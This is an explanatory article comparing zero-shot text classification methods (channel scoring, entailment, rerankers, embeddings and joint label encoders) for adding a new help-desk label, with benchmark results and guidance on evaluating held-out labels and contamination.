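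Channel scoring gains little over corrected direct scoring overall, but the results vary widely by task. It raised accuracy from 35.3% to 48.7% on Yahoo's 10 topics and from 37.6% to 51.4% on DBPedia's 14. When classifying electronics reviews as positive or negative, it lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 65.8%. A help desk with many topics is more like the first two tasks.

Kumar and colleagues' method, Gen-Z, replaces the short label with a description that also says where the text comes from, such as "This movie review leans positive:". They wrote one description per label, had ChatGPT produce 20 paraphrases and checked them by hand. The method adds up the probability of the text under several descriptions z:

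score(c) = Σ_z P(x | z)

If every label has the same number of descriptions, summing ranks the labels the same way as averaging. If the numbers differ, averaging is safer, because a sum can favor a label just for having more descriptions. The best-fitting description often dominates the sum. If a text's log-probability is 3 higher under one description than another, the first contributes about 20 times as much.

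Kumar and colleagues ran each zero-shot test ten times without training data, drawing up to 10 of the 20 paraphrases each time, and reported the average macro-F1. These are some of the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The columns with one description leave out the source of the text, while the others include it where the dataset provides it.

| Dataset | Direct, one description | Corrected direct, several descriptions | Channel, one description | Gen-Z |
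|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.5 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 34.8 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 77.0 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 42.5 | 78.9 | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| Hate speech on a forum | 17.4 | 29.9 | 50.2 | 62.6 |
| Emotion (6 emotions) | 24.9 | 37.8 | 30.3 | 32.7 |

Gen-Z had the best score on 14 of the 17 test sets in this comparison. On SST-2, describing the text as a movie review raised the channel score from 80.0 to 87.1, and using several descriptions raised it to 91.7. Part of Gen-Z's advantage therefore comes from the descriptions rather than the channel direction. On DBPedia, corrected direct scoring came within 1.2 points of Gen-Z when it also used several descriptions.

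Most of Gen-Z's mistakes on DBPedia involved albums, films and written works, whose simple descriptions overlap in meaning, so better descriptions might also help with these errors. The best direct method with 8 or 16 labelled examples in the prompt scored 92.4 on DBPedia, about 12 points higher than Gen-Z. Gen-Z scored higher on the hate-speech forum, with 62.6 against 57.3.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the models companies now use. Kumar and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and left out instruction-tuned ones, arguing that such training makes a model unsuitable for channel scoring. To use channel scoring, a company would also need access to the probabilities of the words in the ticket, not just those in the label.

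### The costs of scoring every word

Channel scoring needs a separate pass over the text for each label. Prefix caching, which greatly reduces the computation for yes/no questions, saves little here because the label comes before the ticket. In the earlier example with 150 labels, the model would have to process the full 47,250 tokens for each ticket, or 472,500 with ten descriptions per label. Kasa and colleagues note that running the labels in parallel shortens the wait, though it doesn't reduce the computation. A method that needs less computation could also shortlist the labels first, as long as it keeps the new label.

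The classifier also needs a prior probability for each label. Yogatama and colleagues used each label's frequency in the training data, but a new label never appears there, so its prior would be zero and the classifier could never choose it. Equal priors avoid this but may overstate the probability of a rare label. If 5% of tickets concern privacy and the other two labels split the rest evenly, the probability of privacy in the earlier example falls from 0.47 to 0.09, and login becomes the most probable label at 0.55. The company could estimate the prior by sorting about a hundred recent tickets by hand.

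Many of the scored words have nothing to do with the label. In the example, "my" had the same probability under every label and so cancelled out, but greetings, order numbers and signatures rarely cancel exactly. If each token in a 200-token ticket has a log probability 0.05 higher under one label than under another, the total difference is 10, which makes the first label about 22,000 times as probable as the second. Small errors can therefore add up to a high probability for the wrong label, so the company should check the probabilities against labelled tickets before using them to decide which cases need a person.

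Adding up a score over every token also makes the classifier more sensitive to the hardware and numerical precision used to run it. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026, *Same Text, Different Prediction*) moved small trained classifiers from a full-precision GPU to a CPU that used 8-bit numbers. The move changed about 0.3% of the labels from discriminative classifiers and about 5.6% of those from channel classifiers. Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*) also found channel LSTMs more sensitive to low precision than discriminative ones. A company that compresses its model to save money should repeat its accuracy tests afterwards.

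### Accuracy on labels with examples

Channel scoring may also be less accurate on the labels seen in training. With full training sets, Yogatama and colleagues' discriminative LSTM beat their shared channel model on all six datasets, by 92.1% to 90.6% on AG News and by 73.7% to 69.3% on Yahoo. With between 5 and 1,000 examples per class, the channel model won in almost every case except on AG News. Ng and Jordan proved a similar pattern for simple linear classifiers in 2001. The generative kind, which models the text as well as the label, approaches its best accuracy with fewer examples, but that best is lower than the discriminative kind's.

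Kasa and colleagues tested whether this still holds for transformers. They trained models from random weights on nine datasets, using either 128 to 4,096 examples or the full training set, which ranged from 6,920 to 120,000. The models included a BERT-style encoder with a classification head, a GPT-style channel model, a masked model that fills in the label as a missing word, and a diffusion model that restores masked words in several steps. Which model performed best depended on both the amount of data and the number of layers.

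| Model size | Small training sets, from 128 examples | Large training sets, up to the full data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | None: all close to guessing | Encoder with a head |
| 6 layers | Diffusion model | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Channel and diffusion models ahead of the encoder | Masked model |

The channel model beat a fixed head when there were few examples and the network was fairly large, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. Kasa and colleagues also trained the GPT-style model with the label at the end of the text, which makes it a direct model. The comparison is unusually clean because only the label's position changes. Putting the label first generally gave better and steadier results with little data, while putting it last worked better with plenty of data.

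The channel model was also less robust to damaged text than the encoder. With 12 layers and full training data, its score fell by a tenth when 37.8% of the tokens were missing, while the encoder's score fell that much only when 51.1% were missing.

Every label in these tests had training examples, so the results show what a company might lose on billing, delivery and login, but not what it might gain on privacy. The channel model also started from random weights, so it lacked the general knowledge that makes a label's name useful. Min and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2 and found a much earlier crossover. Training a few vectors in front of the input worked well for channel scoring with up to 16 labelled examples in total, but by 64 examples, training only the output matrix of a direct model gave higher accuracy.

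## Scoring text and label as a pair

*Pair scoring* takes a text and a description of one label and produces a single number for how well they match, whereas direct and channel scoring use the probability a language model assigns to a string of words. The classifier scores the text against every candidate label and picks the label with the highest score. To add a privacy label, the company writes a description of it and scores one more pair for each text. The main kinds of pair scorer are entailment models, rerankers and embedding models. They differ in what counted as a match in training and in whether they process the text and the label together.

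### Entailment, relevance and similarity

A text *entails* a statement if the statement follows from it. "The courier lost my parcel" entails "A delivery went wrong", but not "The customer wants a refund", however likely that may be. Researchers have built large datasets of sentence pairs for this task, which they call natural language inference. MNLI, a widely used one, marks each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A model trained on such pairs can classify tickets in four steps:

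1. Turn each label into a sentence, the *hypothesis*, with a template such as "this text is about privacy".
2. Join the ticket, called the *premise*, to one hypothesis.
3. Run the model on the pair and record its score for entailment.
4. Repeat for the other labels and pick the one with the highest score.

The model still has a fixed head, but its rows stand for relations such as entailment and contradiction. These relations stay the same when the company's categories change, because the category name, such as "privacy", is now part of the input.

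A *reranker* is a search engine model that takes a query and a document together and scores how relevant the document is. For classification, the ticket replaces the query and the label descriptions replace the documents. The procedure is otherwise the same as for entailment. *Forget NLI, Use a Dictionary* (2024) argues that topic classification depends on whether a label is relevant to a text, while entailment training teaches logical relations between sentences. On that view, reranker training suits topic classification better.

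An *embedding model* processes the ticket and the label description separately and turns each into a vector. The score is usually the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If f(x) is the ticket's vector and g(c_j) is the vector for label j, both scaled to length 1, then

s_j = g(c_j) · f(x)

This is the formula for a fixed head's logit, w_j · h, with g(c_j) in place of w_j. An embedding classifier is therefore a head whose rows come from the label text instead of from labelled examples. Here is an invented case with vectors of only two numbers, for a deletion request at (0.6, 0.8):

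| Label | Row computed from the label text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| billing | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| delivery | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |
| login | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| privacy | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |

Without the last row, the ticket would go to login. Adding that row changes the answer but not the other three scores.

OpenAI's CLIP uses the same mechanism for images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to pick out the correct pairings in a batch of images and captions. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the rest, so no caption is wrong every time. To build a classifier, an engineer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the phrases into rows, which the program stores and reuses for every image. In 2021 this gave 76.2% accuracy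 on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training images. The phrase matters because a class name alone can be ambiguous, such as "crane", which may mean a bird or a machine. Later researchers trained the prompt's vectors instead of writing the phrase by hand.

Stored rows reduce the computation an embedding model needs for each ticket. With 150 labels, it runs once and then computes 150 dot products, while an entailment model or reranker has to run 150 times. The disadvantage is that the embedding model computes the ticket's vector before it has any information about the labels, so that one vector has to contain whatever might be needed to score any of them.

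### Training on some labels and testing on all

A company can also train a pair scorer on its old tickets. The model computes a score s for each pair of text and label, then converts it to a probability, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The target y is 1 if the pair matches and 0 otherwise, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s is σ(s) − y. Training on a billing ticket therefore raises the score of "this text is about billing" and lowers the scores of the delivery and login hypotheses.

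No training pair contains the privacy hypothesis, so training does not directly lower its score. If the company paired every old ticket with "this text is about privacy" as a wrong answer, training would only push that score down, as it does for an unseen label in a softmax head. Yin and colleagues left the unseen labels out of their training pairs. Training can still favour the hypotheses in the training pairs, because the labels share the model's weights, as in channel scoring.

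Their 2019 experiments tested this on topics, emotions and situations. For topics, they used Yahoo questions with ten labels. They trained on five labels, with 130,000 examples each, and tested on all ten, then repeated this with the two halves swapped. They did the same for nine emotions and for 11 situations, such as a need for water or shelter, adding a "none" option in both tasks. The models included BERT trained only on the task's text-label pairs and BERT trained first on MNLI and then on the same pairs.

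To correct for bias toward seen labels, the entailment models also used a stricter rule for them. When the model accepted both a seen and an unseen label, the seen label was chosen only if its probability was at least 0.05 higher. For example, if billing was a seen label with a probability of 0.90 and privacy an unseen one with 0.87, the ticket would go to privacy.

The table gives accuracy for topics and weighted F1 for the other tasks. A and B are the two halves used for training.

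| Task and training half | BERT on pairs: seen | BERT on pairs: unseen | MNLI first: seen | MNLI first: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, A | 72.6 | 44.3 | 70.9 | 52.1 |
| Topics, B | 80.6 | 34.9 | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Emotions, A | 35.6 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 26.6 |
| Emotions, B | 37.1 | 14.2 | 33.9 | 21.4 |
| Situations, A | 72.4 | 48.4 | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Situations, B | 63.8 | 42.9 | 68.4 | 47.8 |

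Entailment training raised scores on unseen labels by 5 to 10 points in every row, but lowered scores on seen topics and emotions by 2 to 3 points. Without it, BERT scored 44.3% on unseen topics, hardly better than the 43.3% that Yin and colleagues got without any training on the task, by averaging word vectors. Even the model with entailment training scored 19 to 32 points lower on unseen topics than on seen ones.

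It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from entailment. Yin and colleagues say the plain BERT model simply picks the most probable label, so the 0.05 margin may account for part of the difference. They also chose the margin using development data that included examples of the supposedly unseen labels. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, consider this overlap a flaw in any claim about unseen labels. A company with no privacy tickets could not choose its margin this way.

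Training on five topics seems to have improved accuracy on the other five. With no task training, the MNLI model scored 37.9% on the ten topics. In the other experiment, each topic was unseen in one of the two runs, and accuracy on the unseen topics averaged 48.7% over both runs, though the margin may also have helped. By contrast, the image classifiers that Mai and colleagues trained with a softmax head lost most of their accuracy on absent classes.

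The source of the training pairs also matters. Yin and colleagues trained another BERT model on 100,000 Wikipedia articles, pairing each with its own categories and with random wrong ones. It reached 52.1% on topics without training on any Yahoo data, compared with 45.7% for three entailment models combined. But it scored only 27.7 on situations, where the combined models scored 38.0. Wikipedia categories are mostly topics, so the training pairs included few examples of situations such as someone needing shelter.

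Longer descriptions did not always help. The combined models scored 48.4% on topics when the hypothesis contained the label's name and 26.0% when it contained only a dictionary definition. The definition of sport was "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition", which is unlike the way people write when they ask about football. For the privacy label, a plain phrase such as "the customer wants their data deleted" is probably a better starting point than the wording of the law.

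### Entailment or word matching?

Ma and colleagues doubted that entailment training contributed much to performance. BERT's pretraining, which comes before any entailment training, includes predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document. They used this prediction directly, placing the hypothesis before the text and taking the score for "follows" as a measure of how well the two match. The table compares this method with the best of Yin and colleagues' three entailment models on each dataset.

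| Dataset | Best entailment model | BERT without entailment training |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo topics | 43.8 | 53.1 |
| AG News topics | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Snips intents | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Emotions | 24.7 | 16.1 |
| Situations | 37.2 | 19.9 |

Entailment training helped only with emotions and situations, and the scores there were low for every method.

Ma and colleagues then shuffled the words of each input. The MNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo and 2.7 on AG News, and fell by 6.4 on SST-2. A model that depended on sentence structure should have lost far more. They suspected that entailment models react mostly to particular words and to overlap between the two texts. *UNMASK* (2026) supports this. It tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI and found that removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the predicted probability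 by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. At a help desk, such a model could send "I don't want a refund, I want my details deleted" to billing because it contains the word "refund".

The models were also unstable. Five training runs on MNLI reached nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, between 90.0% and 90.8%, but ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on Yahoo and from 50.0% to 77.7% on AG News. Using labelled examples from the target domain to choose among runs narrowed the Yahoo range to 44.2% to 51.7%, even though those examples belonged to classes that were not in the test. The company could use its old billing and delivery tickets to choose among runs in the same way.

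The objection has several answers, but none is complete. Word matching is less of a fault in topic classification than in logic, since a shuffled article about football is still recognisably about football. The shuffling test is therefore more worrying for sentiment, where "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap" contain the same words. Ma and colleagues tried three methods of training models to rely less on word overlap, which made them more robust on a test of entailment but brought no real gain in classification. *LIME* (2022) had more success with self-training and reports that this removed much of the variation between domains.

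If topic classification depends largely on similar words and subjects, an embedding model might do it as well as an entailment model. In *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification*, Schopf, Braun and Matthes (2022) found that plain embedding similarity scored higher than the best entailment model on three of four topic datasets: 59.8 to 47.2 on newsgroup posts, 80.1 to 72.6 on AG News and 51.3 to 43.1 on Yahoo. On the fourth, a set of medical abstracts, the entailment model scored higher, 57.3 to 46.5. The researchers had expected entailment models to do better because they can compare every word of the text with every word of the label.

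A further step nearly closed that gap. Schopf and colleagues averaged the vectors of the unlabelled documents closest to a label's keywords and used that average as the label's row. The best version scored 56.5 on the medical abstracts and 55.8 on Yahoo. A company could build its privacy row from incoming tickets in the same way, if enough of them are about privacy.

### Thirty-eight models on the same datasets

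Most of these studies compared only one or two kinds of scorer. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets: 11 for topics, six for sentiment, three for intents and two for emotions. The datasets had between two and 77 labels. Every model got the same label descriptions, and the study used no labelled examples from the benchmark to train models or choose settings. The language models answered multiple-choice questions, with each option scored by its next-token probability. The table shows macro-F1 for the model with the best overall average in each group. The last row is a BERT model that was not trained to match texts to labels.

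| Group and best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker: Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Language model: Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding: gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Entailment: deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Untrained for matching: bert-large-uncased | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

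The last row is consistent with the good results Ma and colleagues got from BERT without entailment training, because the two studies used BERT differently. Aarab compared BERT's vectors for the text and the label, and those vectors alone are a poor basis for matching. Ma and colleagues used BERT's trained ability to judge whether two sentences belong together.

The reranker's lead depends on its size. It has 8 billion parameters, while the entailment models typically have around 300 million. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of the same reranker scored 0.61, about level with the best embedding and entailment models. Embedding models gained much less from size. Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.58 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 with 8 billion. Among language models, scores differed greatly between families. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.65, while Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size,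 scored 0.43.

Aarab limited the comparison to models with at most 12 billion parameters to focus on those suited to fast, affordable use. The results therefore do not show how the much larger models that companies can now rent would rank. The multiple-choice format may also have reduced the language models' accuracy, since Cook and Song found that it was several points less accurate than scoring the full labels.

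For a help desk, the intent scores are more relevant than the overall average, though they come from only three datasets, one of which had just two labels. On intent, the best embedding model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, reached 0.65 and the small gte-modernbert-base reached 0.62, while no language model or entailment model scored above 0.48. Embedding models also offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. One small reranker, gte-reranker-modernbert-base, came close, with an overall score of 0.58.

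Every group of models scored low on emotions, with best scores of 0.51 for an embedding model, 0.49 for a reranker, 0.44 for an entailment model and 0.37 for a language model. One of the two datasets has 32 emotions, many of which must overlap. Another reason, suggested by Yin and colleagues, is that recognising an emotion often takes inference from everyday knowledge. One of their test texts, "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", has the label fear, although no word in it means anything like fear. A label name alone is therefore not a reliable way to flag anxious or angry customers.

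The benchmark is also relevant to Ma and colleagues' objection, because entailment skill does seem to carry over to classification, at least on average over 22 datasets. Entailment models trained on several entailment datasets scored 6 points higher on average than older ones, and models with better entailment scores were also better classifiers. But entailment models improved little as they grew, and rerankers classified well even with moderate entailment scores.

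Some of the public test data may have been in the models' training text. Aarab excluded models that listed the datasets as training tasks, but could not rule out undocumented overlap. Models ranked similarly on eight other classification tasks (rank correlation 0.69). All of these are fully unseen tests, so they don't show whether training on old tickets would suppress a new label.

### Reading all the labels together with the text

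Entailment models and rerankers score one label at a time, so a label's score cannot depend on the alternatives. "Account problem" may be a good label for a deletion request if the other choices are billing and delivery, but not if privacy is on the list. Scoring each pair separately also means processing the ticket again for every label.

*GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) puts the ticket and all the labels into a single input, with a special marker before each label. An encoder processes everything at once, so each label can influence how the model represents the ticket and the other labels. The model extracts one vector t for the ticket and one vector c_k for each label. Each label's score is either the dot product t · c_k / τ, where the constant τ controls the spread of the scores, or the output of a small network that takes t and c_k together. The same scoring weights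 apply to every label, so the list can be any length that fits in the input.

The saving in computation is large. With a 300-token ticket and 150 labels of four tokens each, the joint input has 900 tokens, while 150 separate pairs have 45,600. Stepanov and colleagues measured speed on one graphics card, handling one text at a time:

| Model | Texts per second, 1 label | Texts per second, 128 labels |
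|---|---|---|
| GLiClass large | 19.05 | 17.60 |
| GLiClass base | 49.42 | 45.94 |
| DeBERTa large, one pair at a time | 16.82 | 0.25 |
| DeBERTa base, one pair at a time | 24.55 | 0.47 |

Embedding models keep an advantage when the list of labels is very long. *The Million-Label NER* (2026), a paper on finding names of things such as people and chemicals in text, compares the two designs. If the text has n tokens and the labels have m, computation grows with (n + m)² when the model reads text and labels together, and with n² when it uses stored label vectors. In the example with 150 labels, the difference is ninefold.

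GLiClass is about as accurate as the best entailment model in the comparison, or somewhat more accurate. Stepanov and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.719 over 14 datasets for the large version of GLiClass, and 0.682 over 13 datasets for the entailment model. On the 13 shared datasets, the averages are 0.729 and 0.682. The whole lead comes from financial news, spam and Snips. On the other ten datasets, both models average 0.685. GLiClass had also trained on 1.2 million examples that included text classification and sentiment, so some of the labels may not have been new to it.

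Stepanov and colleagues found other problems with long label lists. As the number of labels grew, each marker paid less attention to its own label's words, and short texts with many labels gave poor text vectors. They added training data with varied numbers of labels to reduce both effects. The input limit is about 1,024 tokens, so a list of 1,000 labels would have to be cut or split. Adding the label "privacy" can also change the results for the old labels, as it can with a label list in a prompt, so the company should retest them after every change.

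A few labelled examples help a lot once the company has them. With eight labelled texts per label, the large model's average score on eight datasets rose from 0.620 to 0.727, and its score on the 77 bank intents rose from 0.558 to 0.856.

*SCX Router* (Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues, 2026) moved the design to a language model that reads from left to right. The conversation comes first and the labels last, so the program can store its computation for the conversation and discard only its computation for the labels. The system chooses which AI model should answer a request, and its labels include the names of those models. A new name gets a score immediately, but Stepanov and colleagues warn that the score is not calibrated until there is evidence of how the new model performs. The same caution applies to a privacy label, where a score of 0.7 may not mean the same as 0.7 for billing.

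Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, designed a model that processes the text and labels together but is unaffected by label order. A frozen embedding model turns the text into one vector, and a trained layer changes its number of dimensions to match a second encoder. That encoder takes the text vector and one vector per label, with no information about their positions, so reordering the labels doesn't change any score. Each label's score is the dot product of its output vector and the text's output vector, and a softmax then normalizes the scores over whatever labels are on the list.

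They trained the encoder on four news datasets, each with its own labels, and sometimes replaced a correct label with a synonym so that the model would not just memorise label names. They then tested it on four other datasets and compared it with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, before and after fine-tuning Llama on the same training data. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Dataset not used in training | Soft contextualized encoder | Llama before fine-tuning | Llama after fine-tuning |
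|---|---|---|---|
| Arise News | 84.7 | 62.9 | 87.9 |
| AG News | 63.2 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| Yahoo topics | 44.3 | 19.8 | 48.4 |
| MN-DS news | 37.7 | 13.0 | 52.5 |

The fine-tuned Llama outperformed the encoder on all four, though the encoder took only 0.6% as long per pass through the training data, excluding the one-time work of embedding the texts. Both models improved on datasets they had not trained on, so training on several label lists can teach a model to use another list. The improvement on truly new labels may be smaller, because many news datasets share subjects such as sport and business. The encoder also needs labels whose meaning it has already learned, and this version accepts only single-token labels, so "returns and refunds" would need a shorter name.

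## How to test a classifier on labels left out of training

The company has no privacy tickets yet, so it can't measure how well a classifier recognises them. It can run a similar test by treating an existing label as new. For example, it could remove every login ticket from the training data, train on the rest, and then check whether the classifier recognises login tickets from the label's name alone. The result is useful only if no information about the hidden label leaks into training, and if good results on other labels don't mask a failure on one label in the score.

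### Setting up the test

1. Choose the labels to hold out before looking at any results.
2. Remove their examples from the training data, the validation data and the prompt.
3. Train the classifier and choose all its settings using the remaining labels.
4. Test it on fresh texts from both groups, with every label in the candidate set.
5. Repeat with other held-out labels, other wordings and other training runs.

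The choice in step 1 affects how hard the test is. Holding out "login" proves little if the classifier still trains on "password reset". *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) uses text embeddings to filter out labels with nearly identical names. A simpler check is to compare the strings, as Beskorovainyi (2026) did in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*. Beskorovainyi tested a small pair scorer on 1,000 requests in Russian, with the 18 labels reworded in ten ways. The labels had training examples, but most of the wordings were new. With labels in English-derived jargon, accuracy was 0.855 overall and 0.786 after Beskorovainyi dropped the labels that matched a training label or shared its opening letters.

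Validation data is easy to overlook in step 2. Engineers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If that set contains login tickets, they will tend to pick a version that happens to do well on them. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, trained language models to rate the strength of eight emotions in short phrases. When they left one emotion out of training, they also left it out of the validation data.

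Some settings, such as a correction in favour of new labels, must be tuned on labels left out of training, which requires a third group of labels besides those for training and the final test. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, divided 50 animal labels into 27 for training, 13 for tuning and 10 for the final test.

Removing every login ticket from the training data also makes the test less realistic. Before the company had a privacy label, its staff probably filed some deletion requests under billing, and a classifier trained on those tickets learns to do the same. The company could run a second version of the test with a few login tickets left in the training data under the closest other label.

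Step 5 matters because even a thousand login tickets give the company evidence about only one label. Beskorovainyi compared two releases of the pair scorer on labels worded as office slang, with all 18 as candidates. The newer release was 4.8 points more accurate, but it was 1.6 points less accurate without one label that the older release almost never chose. Scores also vary between training runs. Three runs of the older recipe scored 0.550, 0.563 and 0.648 on the same jargon test.

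### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose ten labels are equally common and one of them is unseen. Classifier A correctly classifies 90% of the texts with seen labels and never predicts the unseen label. Classifier B is less accurate on the seen labels but can predict the unseen one.

| | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Overall accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
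| Classifier B | 80% | 60% | 78% | 68.6% |

A has the highest overall accuracy, although it is useless for the purpose of the test. Averaging accuracy over labels instead of texts doesn't help, since the unseen label is still only one of ten. With 77 labels, failing completely on one lowers the average by at most 1.3 points.

The *harmonic mean* of seen accuracy S and unseen accuracy U is

H = 2SU / (S + U)

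The harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes is zero if either accuracy is zero, and it stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. Xian and colleagues chose it because high accuracy on seen classes can raise an ordinary average even when accuracy on unseen classes is low. Researchers who adapt CLIP also use it, but call the two groups base and new classes, as in *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024).

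The harmonic mean gives the two groups equal weight regardless of how many texts each has, so it can't replace the separate figures. It also doesn't show how many of the classifier's privacy predictions are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tickets concern privacy. A classifier that finds 60% of them and wrongly sends 5% of the others to privacy makes 12 correct privacy predictions and 49 wrong ones. Its harmonic mean could still be respectable even though about 80% of the tickets it sends to privacy don't belong there.

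### Keeping the seen labels in the candidate set

Early research on image classifiers mostly tested unseen classes only against each other. This is easier than real use, where the next input may have either a new label or one from training. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued for *generalized zero-shot* testing, which is the partially unseen test applied to images. They held back 20% of the seen classes' images so that they could test on both seen and unseen classes.

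Their results on 50 kinds of animal, ten of them unseen, show how much the easier test can overstate a model's accuracy. A method called SynC classified 73.4% of the unseen animals correctly when it chose among only those ten kinds, but 0.4% when it chose among all 50. Its accuracy on the seen animals was 81.0% whether or not the unseen kinds were among the candidates.

The added difficulty of a longer list can't explain this drop, because guessing at random among 50 classes would still give 2% accuracy. SynC had learned something useful about the unseen animals, but it almost always gave a seen animal a higher score.

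Xian and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider comparison. On a newer version of the animal dataset, the method ALE scored 62.5% when only unseen classes were candidates. With all classes as candidates, it scored 14.0% on unseen classes and 81.8% on seen ones, a harmonic mean of 23.9%. Choosing a method by the easier test can also lead to the wrong choice. On a dataset of 717 kinds of scene, the method that scored highest with only unseen classes as candidates, at 60.6%, scored 0.0% on those classes in the joint test.

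Later methods do better than these, but *RevCD* (2024) still shows a large gap between seen and unseen classes on the animals. It reports 94.5% on seen classes and a harmonic mean of 58.3%, which implies about 42% on unseen classes.

Running both tests on the same model is worthwhile because it helps distinguish two problems. If the classifier does badly on login tickets even when the only other candidates are unseen labels, it probably can't use the label's name. If it does badly only when the seen labels are also candidates, it has the problem that Mai and colleagues found in fine-tuned image classifiers, and a simple correction may fix much of it.

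For classifiers that score each label independently, the second test needs no extra computation. The company can save all the scores once and pick the highest among the labels it wants to compare.

### Calibrated stacking

Chao and colleagues' correction, *calibrated stacking*, subtracts a fixed penalty γ from the score of every seen label before picking the highest:

prediction = the label c with the highest value of f_c(x) − γ·1[c is seen]

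If a classifier scores a deletion request 0.62 for billing, a label seen in training, and 0.58 for privacy, a new label, it picks billing. Subtracting a penalty of 0.05 from the scores of seen labels lowers billing to 0.57, so the classifier picks privacy. The margin that Yin and colleagues applied to seen labels works in much the same way. The penalty never changes the order among the seen labels or among the new ones, so it can't help a classifier that confuses two new labels.

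A larger penalty finds more privacy tickets but also takes more tickets away from billing, as in these four invented cases:

| True label | Billing score | Privacy score | No penalty | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| privacy | 0.62 | 0.58 | billing | privacy | privacy |
| privacy | 0.70 | 0.62 | billing | billing | privacy |
| billing | 0.66 | 0.60 | billing | billing | privacy |
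| billing | 0.81 | 0.35 | billing | billing | billing |

Both penalties give a harmonic mean of 66.7%, but the classifier misses a privacy ticket with the first and misfiles a billing ticket with the second. Which is better depends on how much each mistake harms the company, and a missed deletion request may have a legal deadline.

To compare models without choosing one penalty, Chao and colleagues tried many values, plotted seen accuracy against unseen accuracy, and measured the area under the curve, which is at most 1. For SynC on the animals, the area was 0.583. It was 0.424 for an alternative that first predicted whether an image's label was seen or unseen, then chose among the labels in that group.

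The area is useful for choosing a model, but a working classifier needs a single penalty value. The company should set it on the tuning labels, not on the final test labels. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 0.05 from a probability can change which of two close labels ranks first, but subtracting 0.05 from a logit lowers the odds by only about 5%.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

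Even when "privacy" is an unseen label, a language model's pretraining text will have included a lot about deleting personal data. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the model needs that knowledge to use the label's name.

Labelled examples of the task in the pretraining data undermine this kind of test. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, point out that researchers once used "zero-shot" for classes absent from training, while most now use it for tasks without examples. Neither meaning fits a model pretrained on the dataset with its labels. *Data Contamination* (2022) showed that a language model can memorise labels during pretraining and, under some conditions, retrieve them.

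Pretraining on the test texts without their labels seems much less harmful. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) found that it gave an average advantage close to zero across 25 classification tasks.

Image research gives mixed evidence on how much scores are inflated when test classes also appear in pretraining. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten "unseen" animals in the standard test had been used to pretrain the image network. When they switched to ten animals without this overlap, ALE's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.5%, but the new animals may also have been harder to recognise. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) kept the same test classes and removed them from pretraining. Accuracy on those classes fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%.

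Li and Flanigan describe four ways to look for contamination in language models:

- search the training data for examples of the task
- prompt the model to produce such examples
- check whether its output reproduces a dataset's text exactly, which works only for tasks that generate text
- compare its accuracy on datasets released before and after its training data was collected

The first three methods give strong evidence when they find something, but finding nothing proves little. A search can miss examples in a different format, and most companies can't search a commercial model's training data. Comparing dates catches more cases but also raises more false alarms, since newer datasets may differ in other ways. A late release date also doesn't guarantee that the model never saw the dataset. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI received one dataset before its release, because its creators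 had tried it out on GPT-3 models.

As another check, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) rescored the model on only the test examples that didn't overlap with its pretraining data. This too requires access to that data.

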